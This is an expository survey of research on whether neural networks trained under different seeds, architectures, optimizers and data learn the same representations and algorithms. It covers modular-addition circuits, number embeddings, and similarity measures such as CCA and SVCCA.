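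*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that, in networks of any depth without nonlinearities, the best learning rate under μP approaches a fixed positive number as width grows. Under the standard parametrization, it shrinks towards zero. After a single training step, the fixed number is inversely proportional to the number of trained layers, so a rate that carries over to a wider network need not carry over to a deeper one. Hayou also notes mixed results for μP in language models and image generators. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent work finds that learning rate transfer under μP works mainly early in training. Making it last requires adjusting weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero.

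"We held the learning rate fixed" is ambiguous. If the number stayed the same, a property may be missing from the wide network only because that network trained poorly. If the researcher tuned each width separately, the learning rate changed along with the width, and either could have caused a difference. Training networks at every combination of several widths and several learning rates separates the two effects.

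The same doubt applies to the grid of probe scores. Fu and colleagues used one set of learning rates per optimizer for all three architectures, although Mamba-2 had 28 layers and the other two had 12, so the Muon rate may have suited Mamba-2 less well. Their "Muon" runs also used AdamW for the embedding table, as is common, with the same learning rate as in the AdamW runs. The choice of optimizer must therefore have affected the embeddings indirectly, through changes in the rest of the network.

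### Equal steps, equal compute or equal loss

Well-tuned networks still learn at different speeds, so whether a property looks universal can depend on when the researcher compares them. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained a small ResNet with 0.3 million weights and a large one with 43.9 million. They defined a network's progress as its position along the shortest path from giving every class equal probability to predicting the correct labels. The large network had made more progress after the same number of steps, but the two made very similar predictions when compared at equal progress. The large network therefore seemed to follow the same route faster.

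Comparing the networks at equal compute could give a third answer. If compute per step were proportional to the number of weights, the small network could take about 146 steps for each step of the large one, and might well be ahead.

Networks can be compared after the same number of training steps to test a claim about timing, or at the same loss to test a claim about what equally capable networks contain. But matching on loss often pairs a fully trained small network with a partly trained large one whose learning rate has not yet decayed. Yang and Park also found differences among networks with nearly the same loss, so matching on loss does not rule these out.

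### Number embeddings under controlled changes

The two measures that disagreed about the LSTM, Fourier peaks and linear probes, have an exact mathematical relation. Sort the numbers from 0 to $N-1$ into groups by their remainder $r$ after division by $T$, where $T$ divides $N$. For $T = 10$ these are the groups that share a last digit. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of group $r$ and $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings. Fu and colleagues take the strength $P$ of a single wave, now for $N$ numbers instead of 1,000, and add it up over all the waves that repeat exactly every $T$ numbers, including faster ones that fit into $T$ several times:

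$$\Phi_T = P(T) + P\big(\tfrac{T}{2}\big) + P\big(\tfrac{T}{3}\big) + \dots + P\big(\tfrac{T}{T-1}\big).$$

They then show that

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\|\mu_r - \mu\|^2.$$

The Fourier strength therefore measures only how far apart the group averages are. If it is zero, the averages are equal and logistic regression, the method used to fit the probe, does no better than chance, so a peak is necessary for a probe fitted this way to beat chance. The theorem covers every linear probe, which is slightly too strong, because a linear probe fitted another way can beat chance even when the averages are equal. For example, suppose the numbers 0, 2 and 4 all have the embedding 0, while 1, 3 and 5 have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2. Both averages are 0, but the rule "odd if below −0.5" is right for five of the six numbers.

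A peak, however large, does not guarantee that a linear probe can classify numbers by their remainder. To prove this, Fu and colleagues write each number as $n = mT + r$ and give it the embedding $e(n) = Ar + Bm$. With $T = 10$, $N = 1000$, $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, the numbers ending in $r$ lie between $5r$ and $5r + 2.97$. The last digits therefore form ten separate clusters, and a linear probe can classify every number. If $B = 50$ instead, the embeddings increase with $n$, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals with one label each, so it gets at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right. $\Phi_{10}$ is the same in both cases, because changing $B$ shifts the average embedding for every last digit by the same amount.

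What the peak leaves out is the scatter within groups. Let $S_B$ be the covariance matrix of the group averages and $S_W$ the average covariance within groups. The best separation available along any single direction $v$ is

$$\lambda = \max_v \frac{v^\top S_B\,v}{v^\top S_W\,v}, \qquad \frac{\Phi_T}{N(T-1)\,\lambda_{\max}(S_W)} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac{\Phi_T}{N\,\lambda_{\min}(S_W)},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(S_W)$ and $\lambda_{\min}(S_W)$ are the largest and smallest variances within groups in any direction. In the LSTM, the largest was 8,569 times the smallest. At $T = 10$ the upper bound is therefore about 77,000 times the lower one, so the peak says almost nothing about whether a probe will work. The LSTM's actual $\lambda$ was about a hundredth of the Transformer's, despite its larger peak.

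Fu and colleagues next changed the data while keeping a 300-million-parameter Transformer, the Muon optimizer and 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The scores are again for the last digit.

| Change | Probe score |
|---|---|
| None (context of 1,024 tokens) | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
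| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Only 1 number visible | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | chance |

The Fourier peaks were nearly identical in all ten conditions. The last row matters most because random draws preserve how often each number occurs but destroy every other pattern involving numbers, and the peaks remain. This agrees with the earlier control, in which the word counts showed the same peaks without any network.

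The random-draw network is a better control for the probe than the counts are. A probe given only counts has one value per number, so it could hardly sort a thousand numbers into ten classes even if the counts held some information about last digits. In the random-draw network, the probe had 1,024 values per number and still failed. So frequency alone explains the peaks but not the separable last digits.

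The other rows suggest that the network learns last digits from several sources. Swapping the numbers keeps realistic sequences of numbers but breaks their connection to the surrounding words, and it lowered performance by 57 points. The conditions that limit context or visible numbers leave the text unchanged and restrict only which tokens the network can use together. These two restrictions overlap, because hiding other numbers also hides much of the text around them. Crossing them would show how much each contributes. All ten conditions used the same architecture and optimizer, so we also don't know whether another architecture, such as Mamba-2, depends on the same sources.

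The LSTM differed from the Transformer in more than being recurrent, so its failure, which looks like an effect of architecture, may have another cause. It had 101 million weights outside the embedding table, compared with the Transformer's 189 million, and it had dropout and no normalization layers. It was trained only with AdamW. Fu and colleagues found that a 4-layer version did as badly as the 12-layer one, and inferred that capacity was not the problem. That inference is weak, because the failure of a smaller network doesn't show that a larger one would also fail.

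A more informative second experiment gave the 12-layer LSTM residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and require no extra weights. The ratio of largest to smallest scatter fell from 8,569 to 1,048. The probe scores rose from chance to 85 for odd versus even and to 39 for the last digit, still well below the Transformer's. The general claim that LSTMs do not learn separable digits is therefore false, and a researcher who compared only whole architectures could not have discovered this. Removing the residual connections from the Transformer would test whether they matter as much there.

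The tokenizer, which decides how text is cut into tokens, is another part of the setup. It may explain why the representation varied with the seed in the networks that learned only single-token addition. Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers to add numbers of up to nine digits. The tokenizer cuts such numbers into chunks of three digits, and the network has to predict each chunk of the answer,

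$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. Under both optimizers, probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were then nearly perfect. These two tasks also differ in variety, because there are only about 500,000 distinct single-token sums and the network sees each one about a thousand times. A cleaner test kept the task at six-digit addition and changed the tokenizer. Three-digit chunks produced peaks and successful probes, and whole-number tokens produced neither.

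Changing the number base changed which remainders the probes could read. In base 15 they could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, and in base 16 they could read none. The proposed explanation is that arithmetic modulo 10 or 15 splits into two independent smaller problems (modulo 2 and 5, or 3 and 5), but arithmetic modulo 16 does not. Three bases are limited evidence for this rule, and testing base 9 or 12 would provide more.

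Results from released models suggest that size may matter too. The probe cannot read remainders after division by 7 in GPT-2, but it scores 84.4 in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The two models also differ in age, data and architecture, so this comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

### Width, depth and the amount of data

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) used a crossed design to study size, training ResNets on small images at every combination of four depths, between 14 and 38 layers, and five widths. It also included much deeper networks, with up to 164 layers on one image dataset and 224 on another, but only at the smallest width, so no network was both very deep and very wide. The comparison of representations used ten seeds per setup. All the networks shared one training recipe, which is unlikely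 to suit every width equally well, so the learning-rate problem arises here too.

"Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?" uses centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare every layer of a network with every other layer. In small networks the result looked like a checkerboard, because the layers just after a residual connection resembled one another more than they resembled the layers in between. In wide or deep networks, many consecutive layers had almost the same representation, a pattern the paper calls block structure. The experiments also varied width and depth, each in combination with the amount of training data. Narrower networks developed block structure too when they were trained on fewer images. The pattern therefore appears to depend on the size of the network relative to its training data, which a study of width alone could not have found.

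Whether block structure is universal depends on whether one compares its presence or the representations inside it. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained wide and deep networks with new seeds, the block always appeared, though its size and position varied. But the representations inside it were very different from seed to seed. Layers outside the block resembled layers at the same relative depth in other networks, even networks of a different shape with similar accuracy.

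The block arises because one direction of variation dominates the activations and passes almost unchanged from layer to layer. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traced this direction to a small group of images that have similar visual statistics and produce the dominant activations. These images differ from seed to seed and keep changing during training, even after the block has formed. A targeted change to the training procedure eliminated the block, so it looks more like a by-product of the usual training procedure than something large networks need.

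Networks with equal accuracy also made different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues compared 100 deep, narrow networks with 100 shallower, wider ones whose average accuracy was statistically indistinguishable. As a baseline, they compared two groups of 100 deep networks that differed only in seed. Accuracy on individual images differed much more between the two shapes than between the two baseline groups. On ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes, wide and deep networks differed significantly in accuracy on 419 classes, when about 50 would be expected by chance. But the differences were small. On classes of buildings and landscapes, for example, the wide networks scored 74.9% and the deep ones 74.6%.

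### The training paths of 2,296 configurations

The broadest of these experiments is the one that supplied the comparison of small and large ResNets. Mao and colleagues varied six architectures, three optimizers, the batch size (how many examples go into each step), weight decay, data augmentation (random shifts and flips of the images) and the seed. They saved each network about 70 times during training. At each point they recorded the probability $p^n(c)$ that the network gave to each of 10 classes for each of 50,000 training images, which makes a list of 500,000 numbers. This puts very different architectures in one common space. The distance between two saved networks $u$ and $v$ was

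$$d_B(u,v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)},$$

which is zero when all their predictions agree.

A three-dimensional map preserved 76% of the structure in the distances among about 150,000 saved networks, and a 50-dimensional map preserved 98%. In this sense, the training paths all lie near one low-dimensional surface. Architecture accounted for most of the differences between paths, followed by optimizer and batch size.

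Some of the apparent agreement comes from the experiment's design. Mao and colleagues always raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, because this keeps training with large batches from getting worse. Their finding that these two settings hardly mattered therefore applies only when both change together in this way. They also dropped 824 of their 3,120 configurations because those failed to train, and failures were more common among the ViTs and the large ResNets. Their ranking of the factors uses only networks that reached zero training error, so it omits the large effect of any setting that makes training fail.

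The paths also have similar starting and ending points, because nearly every network begins close to equal probabilities for all classes, and every network that learns its training images perfectly finishes near the correct labels. On images outside the training set, where networks finish in different places, three dimensions preserved 63%, and the architectures were easier to tell apart.

Linear classifiers provide a baseline. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, trained them on the same images, some directly on the pixels. These models have no hidden layers in which to learn features and cannot fit the training images perfectly, yet their paths covered a similar surface. A map built from the linear models alone also placed the deep networks fairly well, though it lost some information. As with the word counts, the regularity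 can appear without the process it seemed to be evidence for, in this case feature learning.

Mao and colleagues calculated that three things make the surface low-dimensional for linear models: a few directions account for most of the variation in natural images, the starting weights are small compared with the weights of the true solution, and the number of training steps is limited. The earlier experiments suggest that the images are not the whole explanation for deep networks either. When they trained networks on artificial data that varied equally in all directions, starting from equal probabilities, ten dimensions still preserved 87% of the structure.

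## Small tasks whose learned algorithm can be worked out in full

Fourier peaks, probes and maps of predictions are indirect evidence. Each measures something expected to accompany a certain computation, but researchers have more than once found the same measurement without that computation. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing a task that is small and mathematically well understood, so that they can work out the whole algorithm a network has learned. They train many networks on the task, reconstruct each one's algorithm from its weights and activations, and check whether the algorithms match. They can often derive a list of possible solutions from the mathematics, and compare each network with that list as well as with the other networks.

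### Adding angles on a circle

The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, so $10 + 3 = 1 \pmod{12}$. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and has to pick $c = a + b \pmod{p}$ from the $p$ possible answers. Researchers often choose a prime $p$, such as 59 or 113.

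The clock face also gives a way to compute the answer. Put each number $a$ at an angle of $30a$ degrees, so that 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where the 1 is. A network can do this by storing the cosine and sine of each number's angle, because

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

and a similar identity gives the sine. It then gives each candidate $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

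The whole number $k$, called the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit on the circle. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, the correct answer scores 1, only slightly more than the 0.87 scored by the numbers on either side of it. A second circle with $k = 5$ puts neighbours 150° apart. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. Trained networks usually combine several frequencies like this, so two networks can use the same method with different frequencies.

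### Weak and strong universality

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended this analysis from addition to other groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. It has an identity element, which changes nothing, and every element has an inverse, which undoes it. Addition modulo 113 is one example. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

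Rotations by an angle generalise to matrices. For any finite group, one can assign a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$ so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying matrices. Mathematicians call this a representation of the group, which has nothing to do with a layer's representation of its inputs. The ones that don't break up into smaller ones are irreducible representations, or irreps. In the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them and scores each candidate $c$ by

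$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \operatorname{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, so the best score goes to $c = ab$. If the matrices are rotations, the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so clock addition is a special case.

In one network trained on $S_5$, the sign and standard irreps together explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. The sign irrep equals 1 for even rearrangements and −1 for odd ones, and the standard irrep uses 4×4 matrices. Deleting the product $\rho(a)\rho(b)$ for the standard irrep from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Chughtai and colleagues then examined seven groups with two architectures and four seeds each, and concluded that every network used their algorithm.

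Across 50 seeds on $S_5$, networks differed in which irreps they learned, how many, and in what order. Most often a network learned two, typically sign and standard, but some learned more, including five-dimensional ones that the task does not require. None of the 50 learned the six-dimensional irrep, though that result is still compatible with about 6% of seeds learning it.

Chughtai and colleagues described this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways have the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they share underlying principles, but each network implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The two claims cover the same range of networks but concern different properties. $S_5$ has six irreps besides the trivial one, which allows 63 combinations. Someone who has fully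 analysed one network therefore knows what to look for in the next but can't predict which combination of irreps it will contain.

Even the weak claim was soon challenged. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that a second team trained networks on permutation groups under identical conditions and found a different algorithm. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), the second team's paper, describes circuits built on cosets. The rearrangements in $S_5$ that leave the fifth object in place form a smaller group, and those that send it to the second position form one of that group's cosets. A network can narrow down $ab$ by working out which cosets $a$ and $b$ belong to, without multiplying any matrices. Matrix multiplication was also the least well-supported step in the first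 team's 2023 analysis. The product accounted for only 11% of the variation in the neurons assigned to the standard irrep, and most of the rest came from $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ separately.

### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute arose over modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of one-layer Transformer trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply its inputs, as the cosine identity requires, while the other had constant attention, which can only add them. The paper concluded that the models with ordinary attention used the "clock" algorithm described above and that those with constant attention used a different one, which it named "pizza".

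The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which again is the position of 1. The doubling needs only absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The weakness of the method is that midpoints can fall close to the centre. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have the exact centre as their midpoint, although their sums are 8 and 10. The score therefore carries an extra factor that shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle:

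$$\Big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\Big|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, this formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula 75%. The network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

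They then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. Weak attention produced pizzas and strong attention produced clocks. The switch was fairly sharp and came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. These results cover only networks whose embeddings formed clean circles. That was 34% of the one-layer Transformers that reached perfect accuracy and about 10% or fewer of the deeper ones, so most of the networks learned something that neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm describes.

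### One abstract algorithm for both

In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem splits a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, we can find $10 + 3$ modulo 12 by working modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately, which gives a remainder of 1 in both cases. The numbers 1, 4, 7 and 10 leave remainder 1 modulo 3, and 1, 5 and 9 leave remainder 1 modulo 4. Only 1 is on both lists, so the answer is 1. Each of these lists is called a coset.

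A prime such as 67 has no smaller factors to split by, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets. Suppose a neuron's response to a number follows a cosine of frequency 11. Modulo 66, adding 6 to the number takes it exactly once around the circle, so the neuron responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on. Modulo 67, adding 6 falls about 5° short of a full turn, so the neuron responds almost identically to 0, 6 and 12, but its response gradually changes further along the sequence. In the proposed algorithm, the network uses a few frequencies, each with neurons that fire when the answer lies in a certain approximate coset, and outputs the candidate that fits best across all the frequencies.

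Their theorem also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. With 95% probability, six random frequencies are enough modulo 59 to put the correct answer ahead of every other by a tenth of the maximum score, and eight are enough modulo 590. The number of frequencies they counted in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned every available frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes one such network, in which 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies modulo 23. McCracken and colleagues do not know why these networks differ from the others.

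A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), went further and argued that the pure clock doesn't arise in practice. The values entering the first layer of neurons would lie on a circle if attention added the angles, and would fill a disc if it produced midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and found a disc nearly identical to the one in a pizza network.

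| What one compares | Constant attention ("pizza") | Ordinary attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Correct | Correct |
| Similarity of the two inputs' effects on the score | 99% | 33% |
| Variation in the correct answer's score not tied to $a-b$ (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Shape of the values entering the first neurons | Disc | Disc |
| Neurons that fire on approximate cosets | Yes | Yes |

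The networks differ in the middle rows, which come from Zhong and colleagues' measurements, and agree in the last two. Whether they "use the same algorithm" depends mostly on which rows a claim is about. There is also a factual disagreement over whether the attention layer adds the angles, and on that point the disc is good evidence against the original clock account.

### What keeps an abstract description honest

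If two networks differ at one level of description, you can usually find a more abstract level at which they agree. McCracken and colleagues first hypothesized that networks learn the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem when the modulus has factors. They found that networks often used only one frequency that matched a factor, alongside others that did not, so they widened the definition from cosets to approximate cosets. The new definition has no limit on length, so an approximate coset can be any run of numbers along the sequence, even the whole circle. Any neuron that follows a cosine and then passes through a ReLU fires on such a run, so the claim that neurons fire on approximate cosets adds little to the claim that they follow cosines. The cosine claim is the one that could have been false, and McCracken and colleagues tested it by replacing neurons with fitted cosines and checking that accuracy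 held up.

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers often run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the state from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. They also found maps that scored 100% on a grammatical task in language models with random, untrained weights.

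Most researchers prevent this by requiring the map to be linear, but that assumes networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, and notes that some neuroscientists consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive. Running the same search on untrained networks gives a null baseline, whatever maps a researcher allows. For modular addition, a network that has only memorised its training examples would be another good control, because the description should fail there.

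A description is also more convincing if researchers can use it to make predictions before training. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used only a group's multiplication table to compute which small subspace the embeddings of a network trained on that group should end up in. For $S_5$ there are two equally small candidates, each with 16 of the 120 dimensions. Networks trained on group tasks often memorise the training examples quickly but learn to handle new ones only much later, a delay called grokking. When the embeddings were confined to one of the two candidate subspaces from the start, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 steps to 150.

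They also confined embeddings to irreps that can't tell all the elements apart, and accuracy stopped at the predicted ceiling. That ceiling applies to any network with those inputs. Given only the sign irrep, for example, a network receives only whether each rearrangement is even or odd, so it can do no better than guess among 60 answers. The timing is a better test. Jeong and colleagues started some networks closer to the right subspace, fitted a curve to how long those took, and used it to predict the median time for ordinary networks. The prediction was off by 1.4%, while the four rival curves were off by at least 29%. Still, Chughtai and colleagues' networks often learned more irreps than the smallest subspace requires, so the prediction seems to describe the minimum a network needs better than everything it learns.

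### What widens or narrows the range of solutions

Researchers have documented this kind of variety for longer in recurrent networks. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported that networks with identical hyperparameters learned qualitatively different solutions to the same tasks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found the same for a rhythm-switching task, although one feature, the relative independence of the units that produce the slow rhythm, was mostly consistent across runs.

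In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) measured how much solutions vary among networks that perform equally well, which they call "degeneracy", and examined what controls this variation. They trained 50 networks on each of four tasks, such as remembering a value across a delay, and repeated this under many conditions, training 3,400 networks in all. They compared the networks' behaviour on sequences twice as long as those in training, how their activations change as they read a sequence, and their weights after allowing for differences in the order of units.

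| Factor increased | Behaviour | Internal dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | More alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Feature learning | Less alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Width | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning means that training reshapes the network's internal features instead of relying on its initial random ones. Widening a network usually weakens feature learning, so Huang and Rajan used μP to hold it constant while they varied width. That may be why their wide networks agreed more, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that representations inside the block structure of wide image classifiers differed greatly between seeds. In the row for feature learning, the networks' dynamics converged while their behaviour on longer sequences diverged, which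 is a reason not to judge agreement at a single level.

Agreement across seeds can also come from the training method. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks to add up one of two noisy signals, using ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All 40 found the same solution, in which the running total is a position along a line of stable states. Qian and Pehlevan then trained more networks, penalizing them if the earlier networks' activity could be linearly predicted from theirs. These networks also learned the task, but with oscillating activity and no line of stable states, so the task did not require the solution that the first 40 had found. That solution is universal across the setups tested without the penalty, but it might not appear in a system that learns differently, such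 as a brain.

### When a hard task should force networks to agree

Huang and Rajan's result on task difficulty fits an older idea, the contravariance principle, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so the solutions networks learn are more similar. Yamins and Nayebi turned this principle into theorems in *Contravariance Theory* (2026). They call two layers weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) turns one layer's values into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual units match, apart from their order and scale. Weak and strong alignment are different from weak and strong universality.

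Their first theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinear step. A ReLU unit leaves a crease in the network's function where its input crosses zero. An affine map can move a crease but cannot remove it, so if the networks agree on both sides of the step, their creases have to coincide, and the units that make them must match one to one. This holds only for units that the task uses, meaning that the inputs actually cross the crease and the next layer reads the unit. Let $d$ be the number of units in network A's layer, and $m$ the smallest number of used units with which any network of that architecture can do the task equally well. Then

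$$\text{share of units that match} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}.$$

If a task needs at least 600 used units and the layer has 1,000, at least 60% of the layer's units match. In this theory, $m$ measures how hard a task is.

According to a second theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer and no layer contains redundant units, they are strongly aligned at every earlier layer the theorem covers, except for weight settings that would almost never occur by chance. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks, and between networks and brains, is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks.

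However, the theorem assumes agreement at the last layer, which equal accuracy doesn't guarantee. For $S_5$, for example, two networks could each rely on a different one of the two 16-dimensional candidates and still always pick the right answer. No affine map would turn one network's scores into the other's, because the two irreps have no component in common, so the theorem would imply nothing about their earlier layers.

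Researchers also haven't shown that trained networks are minimal or that training avoids the exceptional weights. Yamins and Nayebi argue that $m/d$ is probably moderate or high in real networks, since larger models keep improving, but they say both conditions are open questions. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1% to 4% of neurons had a close counterpart in every other seed, which suggests that at least one condition fails badly in small language models. The mismatch could come from redundant neurons or from layers that are only roughly aligned.

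### What small tasks cannot establish about large models

Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 possible inputs, so a researcher can check all of them. Group theory also gives the full list of irreps that a network could use. Researchers can't check every input or list every possible feature for a language model, which learns many tasks at once from data with its own regularities, as the number embeddings showed. Chughtai and colleagues did not test whether their results carry over to larger models doing practical tasks.

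The small studies are better at refuting claims. If the choice of irreps varies with the seed in a network with one hidden layer, then identical data and architecture don't guarantee identical circuits. The studies also suggest what to look for in language models, such as a family of related solutions instead of a single one, but finding out whether such families exist there requires comparing language models directly. Even with full access to the weights, researchers can disagree about what a network does. Two teams examined the same published clock network, with every input available, and reached different conclusions about its algorithm.

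## How representational similarity measures work: CCA, SVCCA and CKA

Researchers who cannot work out a network's whole algorithm usually compare its representations with another network's, using a similarity measure that expresses how alike they are as a single number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* catalogues more than thirty such measures. They differ mostly in their invariances, the changes to a representation that leave the score unchanged. Two measures can give opposite results for the same pair of networks without either being wrong.

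### A pair of networks small enough to check by hand

Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices of the two networks' representations of the same inputs, with one column per unit. They can have different numbers of columns. The first step is to centre each column by subtracting its average, so that a unit's baseline level doesn't affect the comparison.

Suppose two networks with two units each look at four photographs, and that their centred activations are these:

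| Photograph | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat, indoors | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| White cat, outdoors | 5 | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Black truck, outdoors | −5 | 0.5 | −5 | −0.5 |
| White truck, indoors | −5 | −0.5 | −5 | 0.5 |

Both networks strongly separate cats from trucks. The first also has a weak signal for colour, and the second has an equally weak signal for indoors or outdoors. In symbols, $X = [10u_1, u_2]$ and $Y = [10u_1, u_3]$, where

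$$u_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad u_2 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad u_3 = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Each of these vectors is centred and has length 1, and no two of them are correlated. The strong unit in each network has 100 times the variance of the weak one.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a classical statistical method for relating two sets of measurements. It finds the weighted sum of units in $X$ and the weighted sum of units in $Y$ that correlate most strongly with each other. Then it finds the next best pair, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same network, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left:

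$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xw_i,\,Yv_i), \qquad \text{mean CCA} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\rho_i,$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the smaller layer. Some papers average $\rho_i^2$ instead. In practice nobody searches for the weights. A program replaces the columns of each matrix with uncorrelated columns of length 1 that span the same space, $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$, and the correlations are the singular values of $Q_Y^\top Q_X$ (the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main directions).

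In the example, the cat-or-truck signals correlate perfectly, so $\rho_1 = 1$. The remaining signals, colour in one network and setting in the other, are uncorrelated, so $\rho_2 = 0$. The mean is 0.5. The factor of 10 has no effect because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the signals.

Applying an invertible linear map to either representation does not change mean CCA, even if the map stretches some directions and shrinks others. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) used CCA partly for this reason. If a layer's activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights absorb $A^{-1}$, the network's output stays the same, so the difference between the original and transformed activations seems not to matter.

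Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that this invariance is too broad. They proved that a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish between layers whose units can be combined to produce any pattern over the inputs, which is generally possible once a layer has as many units as there are inputs. Centred patterns over the four photographs have only three independent directions, so adding almost any third unit to each network would raise mean CCA from 0.5 to 1, even if the two new units responded to different things.

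Their second objection is that stretching a representation affects training. Gradient descent, which reduces error step by step, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. So two networks whose representations differ by a severe stretch may compute the same function now but learn differently if training continues.

### Discounting the weak directions

Raghu and colleagues had a different worry, that plain CCA gives a direction with almost no variance as much weight as the strongest one. Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first finds each layer's principal directions, along which the activations vary most, and keeps just enough of them to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. It then applies CCA to the directions it kept and averages the correlations.

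The SVCCA paper gives some evidence that the discarded directions were dispensable. Restricting a 512-neuron layer of one image classifier to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, without retraining, barely changed the classifier's accuracy.

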